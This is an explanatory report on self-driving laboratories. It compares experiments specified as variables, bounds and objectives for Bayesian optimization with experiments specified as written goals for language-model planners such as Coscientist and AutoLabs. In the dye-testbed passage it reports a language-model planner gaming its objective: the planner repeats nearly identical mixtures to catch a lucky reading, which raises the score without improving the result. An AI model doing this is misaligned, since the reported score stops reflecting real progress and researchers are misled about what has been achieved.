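# Specifying laboratory experiments by parameter space or by written goal

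## Closed-loop laboratories and the decisions they hand over

In a self-driving laboratory, automated equipment runs experiments and software uses each result to choose the next one. Researchers have built them to search for catalysts, battery materials, drug candidates and proteins. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) traces the design to Eve, a robot that King and his colleagues built for early-stage drug discovery and described in 2015. Eve tested compounds in rounds, and the results of each round determined which compounds it tested next.

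A self-driving laboratory differs from ordinary automation in that it chooses which experiment to run next. A robot that works through a fixed list of samples all night is automated, but somebody has already made every choice for it. *Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* (2026), a survey of such facilities, notes that people often confuse the two, and reserves the term "self-driving" for laboratories where machine learning chooses each successive experiment "toward a user-defined goal". In *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery*, Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) list three parts of a typical self-driving laboratory: automated instruments, AI that designs the experiments, and orchestration software that coordinates the two and keeps the data.

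*Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots work through the night mixing powders, baking them in ovens and scanning the products with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next round. If a rack jams, a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the fault from bed. People still set the direction of the research.

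A campaign is a series of experiments run in a loop towards one goal. Its specification sets what the campaign may try and what counts as success. Traditionally, a person specifies the variables (such as temperature or concentration), the bounds on each, and an objective, which is a number the campaign computes from its measurements and tries to raise or lower. The variables, bounds and any further constraints define a parameter space, the set of all experiments the campaign may run. In 2020, a mobile robotic chemist searched one such space of photocatalyst mixtures. With a language model, a person can instead write the goal in prose and have the model work out the rest, much as GPT-4 did in Coscientist, a chemistry system of 2023. What this changes depends on which decisions the model actually takes over.

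### One turn of the loop

In *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe building a laboratory about as simple as a closed loop can be. Its task is to mix red, yellow and blue food colouring with water until the mixture absorbs light the same way as a given target.

At the start of each turn, the software proposes four volumes, for instance 62.5 microlitres of each liquid. A robot arm takes a fresh pipette tip, dispenses the liquids into one small well of a plastic plate, and mixes them by drawing the liquid up and down. A plate reader then measures how strongly the well absorbs light at three wavelengths. The software adds the three readings to its record, revises its estimate of how the volumes affect the absorbance, and proposes four new volumes. The physical work takes about four and a half minutes, and the software takes less than twenty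 seconds to choose the volumes. A campaign runs for 48 turns, or roughly four hours, without human intervention.

King breaks the same cycle into seven steps. In one of them, software translates the chosen experiment into a protocol that the equipment can execute. This step is barely noticeable in the dye laboratory, because four volumes translate almost directly into pipetting. A synthesis with heating, stirring and filtering is harder to translate, and a wrong command can damage equipment or create a hazard.

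The most common method for the choosing step is Bayesian optimization, a statistical procedure that starts from a few existing results. In the dye laboratory, these came from twelve random mixtures. The procedure fits a surrogate model to the results, which predicts the reading for any untried mixture and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function then scores the untried mixtures. A mixture can score well because the model predicts a good result, or because the prediction is very uncertain and the result might be better than expected. The highest-scoring mixture goes to the robot. The whole calculation is numerical and makes no reference to dyes.

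A language-model planner can fill the same role in the loop. At each turn, Qin and colleagues sent the model, Claude Opus 5, the record of mixtures and readings so far, and the model returned the next four volumes, often after writing and running short programs. In all three of its campaigns, it first tried equal parts of every liquid, then each liquid alone. It then fitted various curves to the readings and made smaller and smaller corrections. It had access to a Bayesian optimization library but never used it.

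The language model matched the three targets after 10, 23 and 11 turns. Bayesian optimization needed 21 and 34 turns for the first two and did not match the third within 48. With only one campaign per target and method, this is weak evidence about which method chooses better, and the researchers say that a confident conclusion may need more experiments. For this report, it matters more that they changed little besides the method.

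### Who writes the specification, and who picks within it

Both methods worked to the same specification. People had decided to use four liquids with a total volume of 250 microlitres, and to define success as agreement with the target at three wavelengths. The methods differed only in how they picked the next experiment. "The AI designed the experiments" can mean either that the AI wrote the specification or that it picked the next experiment within it.

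The dye results show why it matters to distinguish the method that picks mixtures from the objective that scores them. For the second target, the two pickers finished with visibly different colours, but both counted as matches because the plate reader's filters covered three wavelengths and the objective ignored the rest of the spectrum. A better picker would not have helped. The objective also caused a problem late in the language model's campaigns. Once the model had attributed the remaining error to measurement noise, it kept repeating nearly identical mixtures to get a lucky reading. This can raise the best score without improving the mixture, and the objective people had written rewarded it.

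Writing the specification is easy to underrate because it happens before the robots start to move. *Automated navigation of condensate phase behavior with active machine learning* describes a laboratory that maps the conditions under which molecules in solution gather into droplets. Humans there are "only tasked with defining the initial search space", a more important job than "only" suggests. *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* reports that experts must still settle the objectives, assay design, screening thresholds and biological constraints before the first cycle begins, and that this is one of the main things keeping the field from full autonomy.

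### Four degrees of delegation

Several published scales rank laboratories by autonomy, often by analogy with self-driving cars, and they disagree about where a self-driving laboratory belongs. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories*, a policy review, sets the minimum at level 3 of 5. The condensate laboratory is self-rated at level 4. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026) treats level 5, full autonomy, as "synonymous with the self-driving laboratory". King uses a scale from 0 to 5 that places a closed loop at level 3 when people specify the objective, the available actions and the boundaries.

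Part of the trouble seems to be that a single number has to cover both decisions. *Molecular LLM Agents* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of the vagueness by classifying systems by the feedback loop they close: none beyond a fixed workflow, a computational loop, a physical loop, or one in which the system sets the scientific agenda. But a model that picks dye volumes and a model that writes its own objective could be placed at the same level, provided both learn from physical measurements. Classifying systems by the decisions the language model makes gives a different set of four categories.

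| Role of the model | Who chooses the question | Who writes the specification | Who picks the next experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Interface | People | People | People, or an algorithm they selected |
| (b) Picker | People | People | The model |
| (c) Author | People | The model, wholly or in part | An algorithm, the model, or both |
| (d) Questioner | The model, within a brief from people | The model | The model, or programs it wrote |

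When the model serves as an interface, it translates a scientist's instructions into steps the laboratory can run. *From Prompts to Protocols* (Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz, 2026) presents a system in which a scientist can type a request to put 10 millilitres of each of three reagents into a flask, stir for 20 seconds and run mass spectrometry. The model turns this into a protocol, the laboratory software checks it for errors, and the user must approve it before anything runs. The model can also be an interface to a full optimization loop. With *NIMO Controller* (Yoshikawa and Tamura, 2026), the user uploads a file that lists every candidate experiment and specifies which algorithm will pick among them; the model only assembles the sequence of equipment commands.

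The dye laboratory uses the model as a picker. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes another example, in which an agent chooses which samples to send to an analytical instrument, within limits that people have set for the campaign. In a simulation that replayed stored data, the agent measured the highest-yielding reaction condition at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order.

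In *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a user states an aim in ordinary language, a language model sets up the campaign and writes the program that runs it, and a Bayesian optimizer picks most of the experiments. In one campaign on a flow reactor, the operator asked for greener conditions as well as a higher yield, but gave no formula for "greener". The model wrote a "green score" based on the amounts of catalyst and reagents and the dose of light, and the optimizer then worked to raise both that score and the yield. The language model therefore wrote part of the specification that the optimizer worked within, whereas in the dye laboratory a language model picked experiments within a specification written by humans. A description of a laboratory is thus incomplete if it says only whether a Bayesian optimizer or a language model is used, and not which decisions each one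 makes.

In the most autonomous laboratories, the model chooses what to investigate. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (Mansouri, Kimura and colleagues, 2026), several agents proposed research questions for an instrument that controls quantum spins in diamond with microwave pulses. Another agent, acting as principal investigator, rejected 75 proposals over about 30 hours before accepting a proposal to find how few calibration measurements are needed to predict the spins' response to a whole family of pulse sequences. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes a yeast research system at Chalmers University in Sweden that also identifies promising biological questions and recommends experiments to test them.

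Even so, people set the limits of both projects. The diamond researchers built the apparatus and preset its operating limits, and the agents' instructions called for a mathematically substantive problem in machine learning or information science. King, also the senior author of the yeast study, says human scientists remain essential for defining research priorities.

The four degrees describe what happened in a given campaign better than they describe a piece of software, because the boundaries between them are not sharp and one product can move between them within an afternoon. The agent from Angelopoulos and colleagues that turns a typed recipe into a protocol will also write the definition of an optimizer on request. The operator of the flow reactor supplied files that described the available chemistry and the search space, so the model there wrote some parts of the specification and edited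 others.

Delegation also changes which mistakes the loop can detect. If the picker chooses a poor mixture, the next reading shows it. But the loop scores every reading against the objective, so no reading can show that the objective was badly chosen. This applies even more strongly to the question itself. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that a system can follow its protocol, measure correctly and reason consistently while pursuing the wrong question.

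### Explicitness, reviewability, predictability and flexibility

Whether a given degree of delegation is worthwhile depends on four qualities, and a laboratory can improve on one while getting worse on another.

*Explicitness* is the degree to which the specification unambiguously states, before the first experiment, what the campaign may try and what counts as success. For example, a rule that four volumes must add up to 250 microlitres is explicit, but a wish for greener conditions is not. King prefers formal languages to natural ones in science because an English sentence may be ambiguous, incomplete or dependent on context, while a formal statement has a defined meaning that a machine can check. A model can make the wish explicit by turning it into a formula, but the model's precise definition of "greener" may not match what the operator meant.

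A specification can be explicit but still hard to check, for instance if it is several hundred lines of generated code and the chemist on duty does not program. *Reviewability* is how far a person with ordinary time and training can examine the specification and the planned experiments before the equipment acts on them. It depends partly on when the plan is written. Yoshikawa and Tamura point out that users have no plan to inspect beforehand if an agent chooses each instrument call as it goes. Their software can instead have the model write the whole workflow first and display it as a diagram of blocks that the user can edit. Möller and colleagues had their agent write the complete experiment request as a document for the operator to read before any hardware received it.

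*Predictability* is how accurately someone with the specification and the results so far could say which experiments will come next, and whether a second run would take the same course. Bayesian optimization has an advantage here, because anyone with the same data, settings and random numbers can in principle repeat the calculation. The difference is less clear in practice. In the dye laboratory, Bayesian optimization opened with random mixtures, while the language model opened with the same five every time. After that, the language model's campaigns diverged. It ran code 12 times for one target and 33 times for another, and the curves it fitted varied by target.

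*Flexibility* is how readily a campaign can take on a new goal, new variables or different equipment without a specialist rebuilding the specification. Lee and colleagues envision laboratories that move between classes of reactions and materials with little reconfiguration. The flow reactor provides a smaller example. Partway through, the operator stopped asking for greener conditions and asked for yield alone. The agent set up a new campaign and carried over all the valid measurements, and within three more experiments the best yield had risen from 48.5% to 58.8%. A programmer who knew the optimizer could have made the same change by hand, so the main benefit to the operator was not needing to find one.

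## Specifying an experiment as variables, bounds and an objective

Bayesian optimization needs a complete specification of the variables, bounds, constraints, objective, budget and stopping rule before a campaign starts. Most of this specification has to be numerical.

A variable is a setting that the campaign may change from one experiment to the next. Continuous variables, such as temperature, can take any value within a range. Discrete variables take values from a list of numbers, such as pressures of 1, 5 and 10 bar. Categorical variables take named options with no natural order, such as solvents. Bounds set the lowest and highest values of each numerical variable, while a categorical variable is limited by its list of options. Some software requires bounds. For example, MathWorks' optimizer needs finite bounds on every variable, according to the company's *Constraints in Bayesian Optimization*.

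Constraints rule out combinations of values that would each be acceptable alone. The *Constraints* page in the manual for BayBE, an open-source optimization library, gives typical examples. The fractions of a mixture must add up to 1. Ethanol must not be used above 150 degrees, where it might be unstable. A mixture may contain at most two of three ingredients.

In mathematical terms, an experiment is a list of values x = (x₁, …, x_d), one for each of d variables. With Ω for the parameter space and f(x) for the value of the objective at x, Ramos, Michtavy and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Optimization of Catalysis with In-Context Learning*, write the task as

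arg max f(x), over all x in Ω,

which means the experiment in Ω with the highest f(x). To lower a quantity such as cost, one maximizes its negative. Nobody has a formula for f. The laboratory has to run x to learn anything about f(x), and even then the instrument returns a reading that differs from f(x) by some measurement noise.

Many campaigns have more than one aim. Dürholt, Asche and colleagues (2025), in *BoFire*, use the example of a chemist who wants a paint with a particular viscosity that also repels water as strongly as possible. The chemist can weight the two aims in advance and combine them into a single explicit objective, or can have the optimizer map the best available compromises (the Pareto front) and choose among them afterwards. To set the weights, the chemist has to decide how far the viscosity can miss its target in exchange for better water resistance before seeing what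 is achievable.

The budget is the number of experiments the campaign may run. The pseudocode in *Embodied Science Agents* (2026) lists it as a required input, along with the search space and a set of initial points, and its loop ends only when the budget runs out. A stopping rule can end a campaign sooner, for instance when the yield reaches a target or further gains look unlikely.

### Optimization libraries as specification formats

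Optimization libraries store most of these parts as typed fields, so the software can reject entries of the wrong type. The introductory example for BayBE, a library from the German company Merck KGaA, is a reaction with three variables. Granularity is categorical (coarse, medium or fine), pressure is discrete (1, 5 or 10 bar), and solvent has a special type for chemical substances, which stores the structures of four candidates as short text codes. The objective is to maximize a measured quantity named "Yield".

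The library builds a parameter space of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 experiments from these entries. When the user requests three, it returns three rows of settings, one of which is medium granules at 1 bar in solvent D. The user runs them, enters the yields (79.8, 54.1 and 59.4 in the example) and requests more. BayBE's developers call the setup the most important part from the user's perspective, which seems right, since afterwards the user only runs the suggested experiments and enters the results.

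Two other libraries, Ax and BoFire, divide the same information slightly differently. Ax comes from Meta. Olson, Santorella and colleagues present it in *Ax* (2025) mainly as a tool for tuning industrial machine-learning systems. The Ax field names below follow an earlier description, *Bayesian Hyperparameter Optimization with BoTorch, GPyTorch and Ax* (2019). BoFire comes from a group of chemical companies and universities.

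| Part of the specification | BayBE | Ax | BoFire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variables and bounds | Parameters: categorical, discrete, continuous or substance | Parameters: range, choice or fixed | Inputs: continuous, discrete, categorical or molecular |
| Rules that link variables | Constraints | Parameter constraints | Constraints |
| Measured quantity | Target | Metric | Output |
| What counts as better | Objective | Objective, inside an optimization configuration | Objective, defined apart from the output |

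BoFire separates outputs from objectives, which is useful when aims change. Viscosity remains the same measured quantity whether the chemist wants it close to a target or as high as possible. Ax also accepts outcome constraints, which are limits on measured results, such as a purity of at least 95%. Unlike with a bound on temperature, the laboratory has to run the experiment to find out whether the result satisfies an outcome constraint.

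All of BoFire's components can be saved in JSON, a plain-text data format, so a laboratory can file the specification with its results, send it to the control software, or compare it line by line with an earlier version. Dürholt and colleagues keep these data separate from the algorithms so that the software coordinating the equipment can read a specification without the optimizer installed. The stored record is not always complete. In BayBE's introductory example, a campaign consists of a search space, an objective and a method for recommending experiments, but no budget. The user presumably remembers the budget or sets it in the surrounding script.

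### How the optimizer chooses

The specification defines which experiments are possible but leaves their order open. The surrogate model and the acquisition function settle that.

The usual surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For every untried experiment x, it gives a normal distribution of possible results, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. A function called the kernel determines how strongly the results of two experiments are correlated, and the correlation is usually stronger when their settings are closer. Suppose the model starts with an expected yield of 40 everywhere and a standard deviation of 10, and the laboratory then measures a yield of 50 at 80 °C with negligible noise. If the kernel assigns 82 °C a correlation of 0.9 with 80 °C, the predicted yield at 82 °C rises to 40 + 0.9 × 10 = 49, and the standard deviation falls to 10 × √(1 − 0.9²), or about 4.4. At 120 °C,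 where the correlation is 0.1, the prediction rises only to 41 and the standard deviation stays close to 10.

Closeness is easy to define for temperatures but harder for solvents. A common method, one-hot encoding, treats every pair of solvents as equally different. The alternative is to describe each solvent by computed chemical properties, so that similar molecules get similar numbers. Fitzner, Šošić and colleagues (2025), in *BayBE*, compared the two in simulated campaigns, using a reaction whose yield had already been measured for all 1,728 combinations of conditions. To reach a 90% yield, the optimizer needed 16 experiments on average with chemical properties and 37 with one-hot encoding, which for part of the campaign did worse than random selection. The parameter space and the objective were identical in both cases, so specifications that allow the same experiments can still lead to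 quite different campaigns.

The most common acquisition function, according to Fitzner and colleagues, is expected improvement: the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any result that falls short as zero. If f* is the best result so far,

EI = (μ − f*)Φ(z) + σφ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ,

where φ is the bell curve of the standard normal distribution and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. Roughly speaking, the left-hand term rewards a high prediction and the right-hand term rewards uncertainty.

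Suppose the best yield so far in a campaign is 50. Candidate A has a predicted yield of 52 with a standard deviation of 1, so z = 2 and its expected improvement is 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054, or about 2.01. Candidate B has a predicted yield of 48 with a standard deviation of 8, so z = −0.25 and its expected improvement is −2 × 0.401 + 8 × 0.387, or about 2.29. The optimizer picks B, even though its predicted yield is lower than that of the best mixture so far. B has only a 40% chance of beating 50, against 98% for A, but it could exceed 50 by much more.

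If B's standard deviation were 7 instead of 8, B would score about 1.91 and the optimizer would pick A. Predicting the next experiment therefore requires the fitted model as well as the specification.

Expected improvement can also determine when a campaign stops. Fitzner and colleagues removed every result above 80% yield from their stored reaction data and stopped each campaign once fewer than half of the remaining candidates had an expected improvement of at least 0.5% yield. All five campaigns stopped this way had already found the best available result. This was a small test on one reaction, and Fitzner and colleagues expect that other stopping rules would also work.

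When measurements are noisy, the highest reading so far may be partly luck, which would make f* too high. *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017) describes earlier remedies as heuristics that can perform poorly when noise is strong. It derives a version of the formula that averages the expected improvement over the plausible true values of past results.

### The mobile robotic chemist

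*A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger, Maffettone and colleagues, 2020) describes what is probably the best-known campaign specified in this way. At the University of Liverpool, a wheeled robot with a single arm carried vials between stations that weighed powders, dispensed liquids, lit the samples and analysed the gas above them. The aim was to find a mixture that releases more hydrogen from water under light, and the objective was the measured rate of hydrogen production.

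The researchers chose ten variables, each the amount of one ingredient. P10, a polymer, is the photocatalyst that drives the reaction. L-cysteine, an amino acid, gives up electrons so that the reaction can continue. The other eight were ingredients that might improve the reaction: three dyes, two bases, two surfactants and table salt. *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?* (Cissé, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, gives the bounds. A vial had to contain at least 1 mg of P10. Each of the other nine ingredients could range from zero to 5 mL, and the total could not exceed 5 mL, so that everything fitted in the vial.

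The robot performed 688 experiments over eight days, and the best mixture was about six times as active as the initial formulations. It contained P10, L-cysteine and the two bases, sodium hydroxide and sodium disilicate, with no dye, surfactant or salt. To check whether the search had been lucky, Burger and colleagues fitted a model to the campaign's data and repeated the search on it 100 times from different random starts. These searches took an average of 161 simulated experiments to reach 95% of the maximum. This is decent evidence that the method was reliable on this problem, although the model was based on data from the original search.

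All three dyes made the reaction worse, and after a few batches the search avoided them. But as Cissé and colleagues point out, the optimizer never learned the general rule that dyes are bad, because it had no category for dyes. It related each dye's amount to the hydrogen rate separately, so with 100 candidate dyes it would have worked through them one by one.

The robot could not add an eleventh ingredient, change the lamp or lengthen the exposure, whatever results it got. It could not try triethanolamine, for example, because the researchers had left it out of the parameter space. Before the campaign, they had used the robot to screen bioderived substances that might supply the electrons. L-cysteine was the promising one, although it produced less hydrogen than triethanolamine, the standard petrochemical choice. They included L-cysteine instead, apparently because they wanted a bioderived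 ingredient. The robot therefore spent eight days improving mixtures based on a substance that the researchers knew was the weaker of the two on its own. That was a sensible research decision, but nobody could reconstruct it from the ten variables and their bounds.

Fitzner and colleagues say that a major downside of basic Bayesian optimization is that the search space must be fixed in advance. If the space contains no acceptable result, the campaign cannot succeed, however well the optimizer chooses experiments. Some methods adjust the space during the search, but Fitzner and colleagues describe them as tricky to implement.

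### Testing an experiment for membership

A fixed space also lets anyone check whether the campaign could ever run a proposed experiment, by comparing each value with its bounds and checking the constraints. In the Liverpool space, a vial with 3 mL of one solution and 2.5 mL of another fails because the total of 5.5 mL is over the limit. A vial with half a milligram of P10 fails because that amount is below the lower bound. A vial with triethanolamine fails because the space has no variable for it.

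Checking whether a space contains a given experiment takes only arithmetic and can be done before the first experiment. A safety officer who worries about ethanol at 160 degrees can check for that combination and, if the space contains it, add a constraint, without estimating how likely the optimizer is to propose it. For a discrete space, BayBE deletes the forbidden combinations from the list of candidates, so the optimizer never scores them. A space of 36 experiments can be printed in full. For continuous variables, BayBE prints a table with the name, type, lower bound and upper bound of each one, which a chemist can read without knowing statistics.

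A few rules apply to a whole batch, such as a limit of 100 mL of a solvent across all its experiments, and checking one experiment at a time will not catch a violation. Some rules are arbitrary code. BayBE accepts a custom function as a constraint, and its manual gives an example that combines the square root of temperature with the cube of pressure. The function still gives a definite answer for every candidate, but a reviewer has to read the code to understand it, and BayBE cannot save a specification that contains one. Checks against the specification also cover only the intended settings, which may differ from what the equipment delivers. In tests of the Liverpool pumps, the dispensed volume could be off by up to 0.05 mL.

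An experiment that passes the membership test is not necessarily safe or sensible. Two of the four "solvents" in BayBE's introductory example are, going by their structure codes, dimethyl ether and propane. Both are gases at room temperature and 1 bar, which is one of the three permitted pressures. The example is only meant to show the syntax, but all 36 of its combinations pass the test. The campaign is guaranteed to stay inside the space, but the value of that guarantee depends on how carefully the space was defined.

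### What the specification leaves implicit

A parameter space does not include the reasons for choosing its variables, as the triethanolamine case shows. It also leaves out most of what a technician would need to know to repeat the work.

This kind of specification omits what the measurement stands for. The objective in Liverpool was hydrogen produced under a home-built combination of LED panels and fluorescent tubes, but the researchers cared about activity in sunlight. They tested the link separately by preparing the best mixture and a control by hand and putting both under a solar simulator. The best mixture was 5.6 times as active as the control there, compared with 6.3 times in the robot's search. The agreement is good, but establishing it took an extra experiment that the objective didn't call for. An explicit objective can also reward the wrong thing, as the one in the dye laboratory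 rewarded lucky readings.

The variables, bounds and objective also leave out the fixed protocol. Every Liverpool vial was purged of air with nitrogen, lit from below while a motor shook the rack, and then analysed by gas chromatography (a method that separates and measures gases). The standard exposure was an hour, and the temperature of the rack drifted between 20.6 and 23.5 °C. With another lamp or a longer exposure, the same ten variables and bounds would define a different set of experiments, possibly with a different best result. Authors can record such settings as fixed parameters in Ax, but the optimizer works just as well without them.

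Every batch also included two control vials with a fixed recipe. Over the campaign, 82 control measurements averaged 670 micromoles of hydrogen per gram of catalyst per hour, with a standard deviation of 61. From these, Burger and colleagues could see that the equipment was stable and how much noise to expect. The controls were part of a sound experiment, but neither the parameter space nor the objective includes them.

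The six parts of the specification don't cover what to do when a run fails. People have to decide whether a suspect run counts as zero, as missing or as a reason to repeat the experiment. By July 2019 the Liverpool system had about one error per 200 samples. Cameras watched every station, and an operator, often at home, judged from the footage whether it was safe to resume. Visible breakdowns like these are easier to handle than silent errors, which raise no alarm. In an earlier test of the capping machine, one vial out of 64 gave an oxygen reading that was off the scale, and its cap twisted easily by hand. If a vial like that had leaked during the search, it might have lost hydrogen and produced a low but plausible reading, which the optimizer would have treated as evidence against the mixture.

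### The expertise needed to write one

The main practical complaint about this form of specification is that it takes too much expertise to write. For those who can write one, the benefits seem large. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, reports that Bayesian optimization cut the number of experiments by 60% to 85% across its case studies, compared with random search and traditional trial and error. The tutorial is meant to promote the method, so these figures probably show it at its best.

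Baird, Falkowski and Sparks (2025) explain in *Honegumi* that many experimental scientists get stuck because understanding the ideas behind Bayesian optimization does not prepare them to use the libraries. The libraries have their own conventions and make assumptions that new users cannot easily see, and the tutorials mostly cover benchmark problems rather than laboratory ones. Möller and colleagues add that even with a good library, someone still has to connect the optimizer to the equipment, keep the campaign running and interpret its decisions, which usually takes both programming and knowledge of optimization.

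Poor settings can waste many experiments, and they are hard to notice from a single campaign because a chemist who accepts the defaults doesn't see how other settings would have done. In the BayBE test, the choice of encoding, a single entry in the specification, more than doubled the number of experiments. Settings may also have mattered in the Liverpool problem. When Cissé and colleagues ran a plain Bayesian optimizer on a simulation of it, the best rate after 150 experiments averaged 11.6 out of a possible 28.4. The 2020 team's optimizer needed an average of 161 virtual experiments to reach 95% of the maximum. This comparison is loose because the simulations may differ in more than the optimizer. But Cissé and colleagues also report that a variant designed for many variables did better than the plain version, and they suspect that other kernels might help too.

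Software can do part of this work. Baird and colleagues' tool, Honegumi, presents the main choices in a grid, such as one objective or several, and generates a working program for each of 4,096 combinations. Large companies can also have a few specialists prepare the tools for everyone else. Dürholt and colleagues report that hundreds of employees at both BASF and Evonik use BoFire, and a scientist at Bayer describes an in-house tool built on it. These reports come from BoFire's developers and contributors, but they suggest that programming is less of a barrier where an employer can pay someone to remove it, which a small university group often cannot do.

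None of these tools supplies the chemical knowledge needed to specify an experiment. Honegumi's tutorials start from a written problem statement and show which options to select in the grid and how to change the generated program. With a real problem, the chemist has to make these choices alone, including which ingredients to vary and the maximum amount of each.

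## From a written goal to a runnable experiment

A language-model planner can choose the variables and their limits from a few sentences. But a robot needs far more detail than those sentences contain, and most of the missing detail comes from sources the user never sees.

### Following one request through a planner

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) presents a planner for a commercial liquid-handling robot called Big Kahuna. The simplest of its five test requests begins "Prepare a set of eight calibration samples for naphthalene in methanol." The user gives the total volume of each sample (10 mL) and the eight masses of naphthalene, from 5 to 50 mg. The robot should then cap the vials and shake them on a vortex mixer for 10 minutes without heating. The request is unusually complete, but it does not specify the vial size, the exact volumes of methanol or the mixer speed.

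The software first places a *system prompt* in front of the request. The developers wrote these standing instructions once for all users, and in AutoLabs they fill about four pages. They list the available vial sizes and the plate that holds each, require samples to fill between 10% and 80% of a vial, and limit the mixer to 1,000 revolutions per minute. A 10 mL sample therefore has to go into a 20 mL vial, because it would overflow an 8 mL vial and fill only 8% of a 125 mL one. The plate for 20 mL vials has exactly eight places. The system prompt tells the model to use its own knowledge of chemistry for much else, including how long to stir and whether a mixture needs heat.

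Some planners then add *retrieved documents*, which software finds by searching a collection for text related to the request. In one variant of AutoLabs, the developers supplied the procedures of three similar past experiments, and the score for getting the steps right rose by 4% to 12% on the four harder requests. Old procedures can supply missing details, such as a customary stirring speed. They can also introduce practices that don't suit the new experiment, and the user may not know which procedures the software found.

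The model also receives *tool descriptions*, short explanations of the functions it may call. AutoLabs has four functions for chemical arithmetic. One converts mass to volume by dividing by the density, which it gets from a language model. The developers' own reference solution uses a density of 1.14 g/mL for naphthalene, so 5 mg occupies 4.39 microlitres and the vial needs 10,000 − 4.39 = 9,995.61 microlitres of methanol. This assumes that naphthalene takes up the same volume when dissolved as it does as a solid. The difference hardly matters here, but the request doesn't give the density or state the assumption.

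A supervisor model then divides the planning among five other models, which clarify the request, calculate amounts, assign chemicals to vials, choose steps such as heating and stirring, and write out the result. The reference plan has six steps: add naphthalene, add methanol, cap the vials, set the mixer to 500 revolutions per minute, wait 10 minutes, and set the mixer to zero. The system prompt requires the last step. The figure of 500 appears in neither the request nor the system prompt, so the planner has to choose a speed itself.

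The planner writes its plan as a structured request, in which every step has a fixed form and a value for each vial. Ordinary code then converts this request into the file that drives the robot. Panapitiya and colleagues used code for this conversion because language models occasionally make mistakes in long files, while their code made none. But the code still relies on a language model for molecular weights, densities and whether each chemical is a solid or a liquid. The user chooses hardware options, such as pipette tip size, with recommendations from a model.

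During execution, the equipment can fill in settings that a request leaves out. In the flow-reactor campaign that Möller and colleagues ran with La Agente Óptima, the agent's first request did not specify the type of NMR scan, so the platform used its default, a hydrogen scan, although the chemists needed to detect fluorine. The instrument rejected the request because the requested scan time suited only the fluorine scan. The agent responded by changing the scan time. The operator realized that the scan type was the problem, and had the agent correct it and restore the original time.

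### Coscientist and its four commands

This way of working goes back to spring 2023, a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023) described the system that became known as Coscientist when a longer account appeared in *Nature* that December. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* counts six tasks in the *Nature* version and calls the system semi-autonomous.

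Its central component was a GPT-4 model called the Planner, which could issue four commands. GOOGLE sent a question to a module that searched the web and summarized what it found. PYTHON ran a calculation in an isolated environment. DOCUMENTATION looked up information in the laboratory equipment's manuals. EXPERIMENT ran the finished code on the equipment or, if there was none, produced instructions for a person to follow.

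The user's prompt could be very short, such as "Perform multiple Suzuki reactions". This names a common way of joining two carbon fragments with a palladium catalyst but doesn't specify the fragments, amounts or temperature. The Planner's standing instructions were to reason about its actions, search the internet, calculate all the quantities and then carry out the reaction. They included a note that understanding a task takes at least ten steps on average. The Planner did not have to ask the user anything if it found the description detailed enough.

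In the main laboratory test, the Planner had to carry out a Suzuki reaction and the related Sonogashira reaction. The researchers had supplied a plate of stock solutions with several possible reaction partners, two catalysts and two bases. The Planner looked up both reactions online, then chose bromobenzene for the first and iodobenzene for the second, along with a catalyst and a base. It calculated the volumes and wrote a program for the liquid-handling robot. The program used the wrong name for a heating and shaking module, which the manufacturer had released after GPT-4's training data ended. The Planner consulted the manual and corrected the name, and the program ran. Chemical analysis found the intended product of each reaction.

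The Planner chose different reagents in different runs. In some it picked a more reactive iodine compound, and in others it picked bromobenzene as less toxic. All of these choices are reasonable and allowed by the user's request. The researchers had limited the choices when they filled the plate, so this test had a kind of parameter space, although nobody had written it down as one.

In the same month, *LLMs can generate robotic scripts from goal-oriented instructions in biological laboratory automation* (Kanda, 2023) reported a simpler version of the idea. GPT-4 wrote programs for the same type of robot from instructions that described a biological experiment without mentioning the robot's movements.

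Coscientist searched the web and equipment manuals for most of the information it needed, while newer planners can start with a machine-readable description of the laboratory. Coscientist discovered that it had used the wrong module name only after writing the program. Newer planners can have laboratory software check a plan before it runs, and some can ask the user multiple-choice questions. The models can also keep working for much longer, as in the flow-reactor campaign, which lasted more than five days and took 1,108 calls to a language model. The basic arrangement of a planner with tools for searching, calculating and running experiments is still recognizable.

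### Direct planning

In direct planning, the model writes the experiment's protocol. AutoLabs works this way, and Panapitiya and colleagues tested it more thoroughly than most. Their five requests ranged from the calibration samples to timed reactions that required moving vials between two plates. They compared 20 configurations and ran each ten times per request. Whenever the planner asked a question, the software gave the same reply, telling it to use its best judgment.

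They scored each protocol in two ways. For the steps they used

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the planner's steps that appear in the reference protocol and R is the share of the reference steps that the planner produced. For the amounts they used a normalized error,

nRMSE = √(mean of (x − x_ref)²) / (max x_ref − min x_ref),

where x is the planner's amount of one chemical in one vial and x_ref is the correct amount. An nRMSE of 0.03 means that the typical error is 3% of the range of correct amounts.

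The lowest nRMSE was about 0.03 and the highest average F1 was about 0.87, though different configurations achieved them. The type of model made the biggest difference. When the developers replaced GPT-4o with o3-mini, an early reasoning model, the error in the amounts fell by 75% with a single agent and by 83% with several agents. Both models are now well out of date, so the kinds of mistakes they made are probably more informative than how often they made them.

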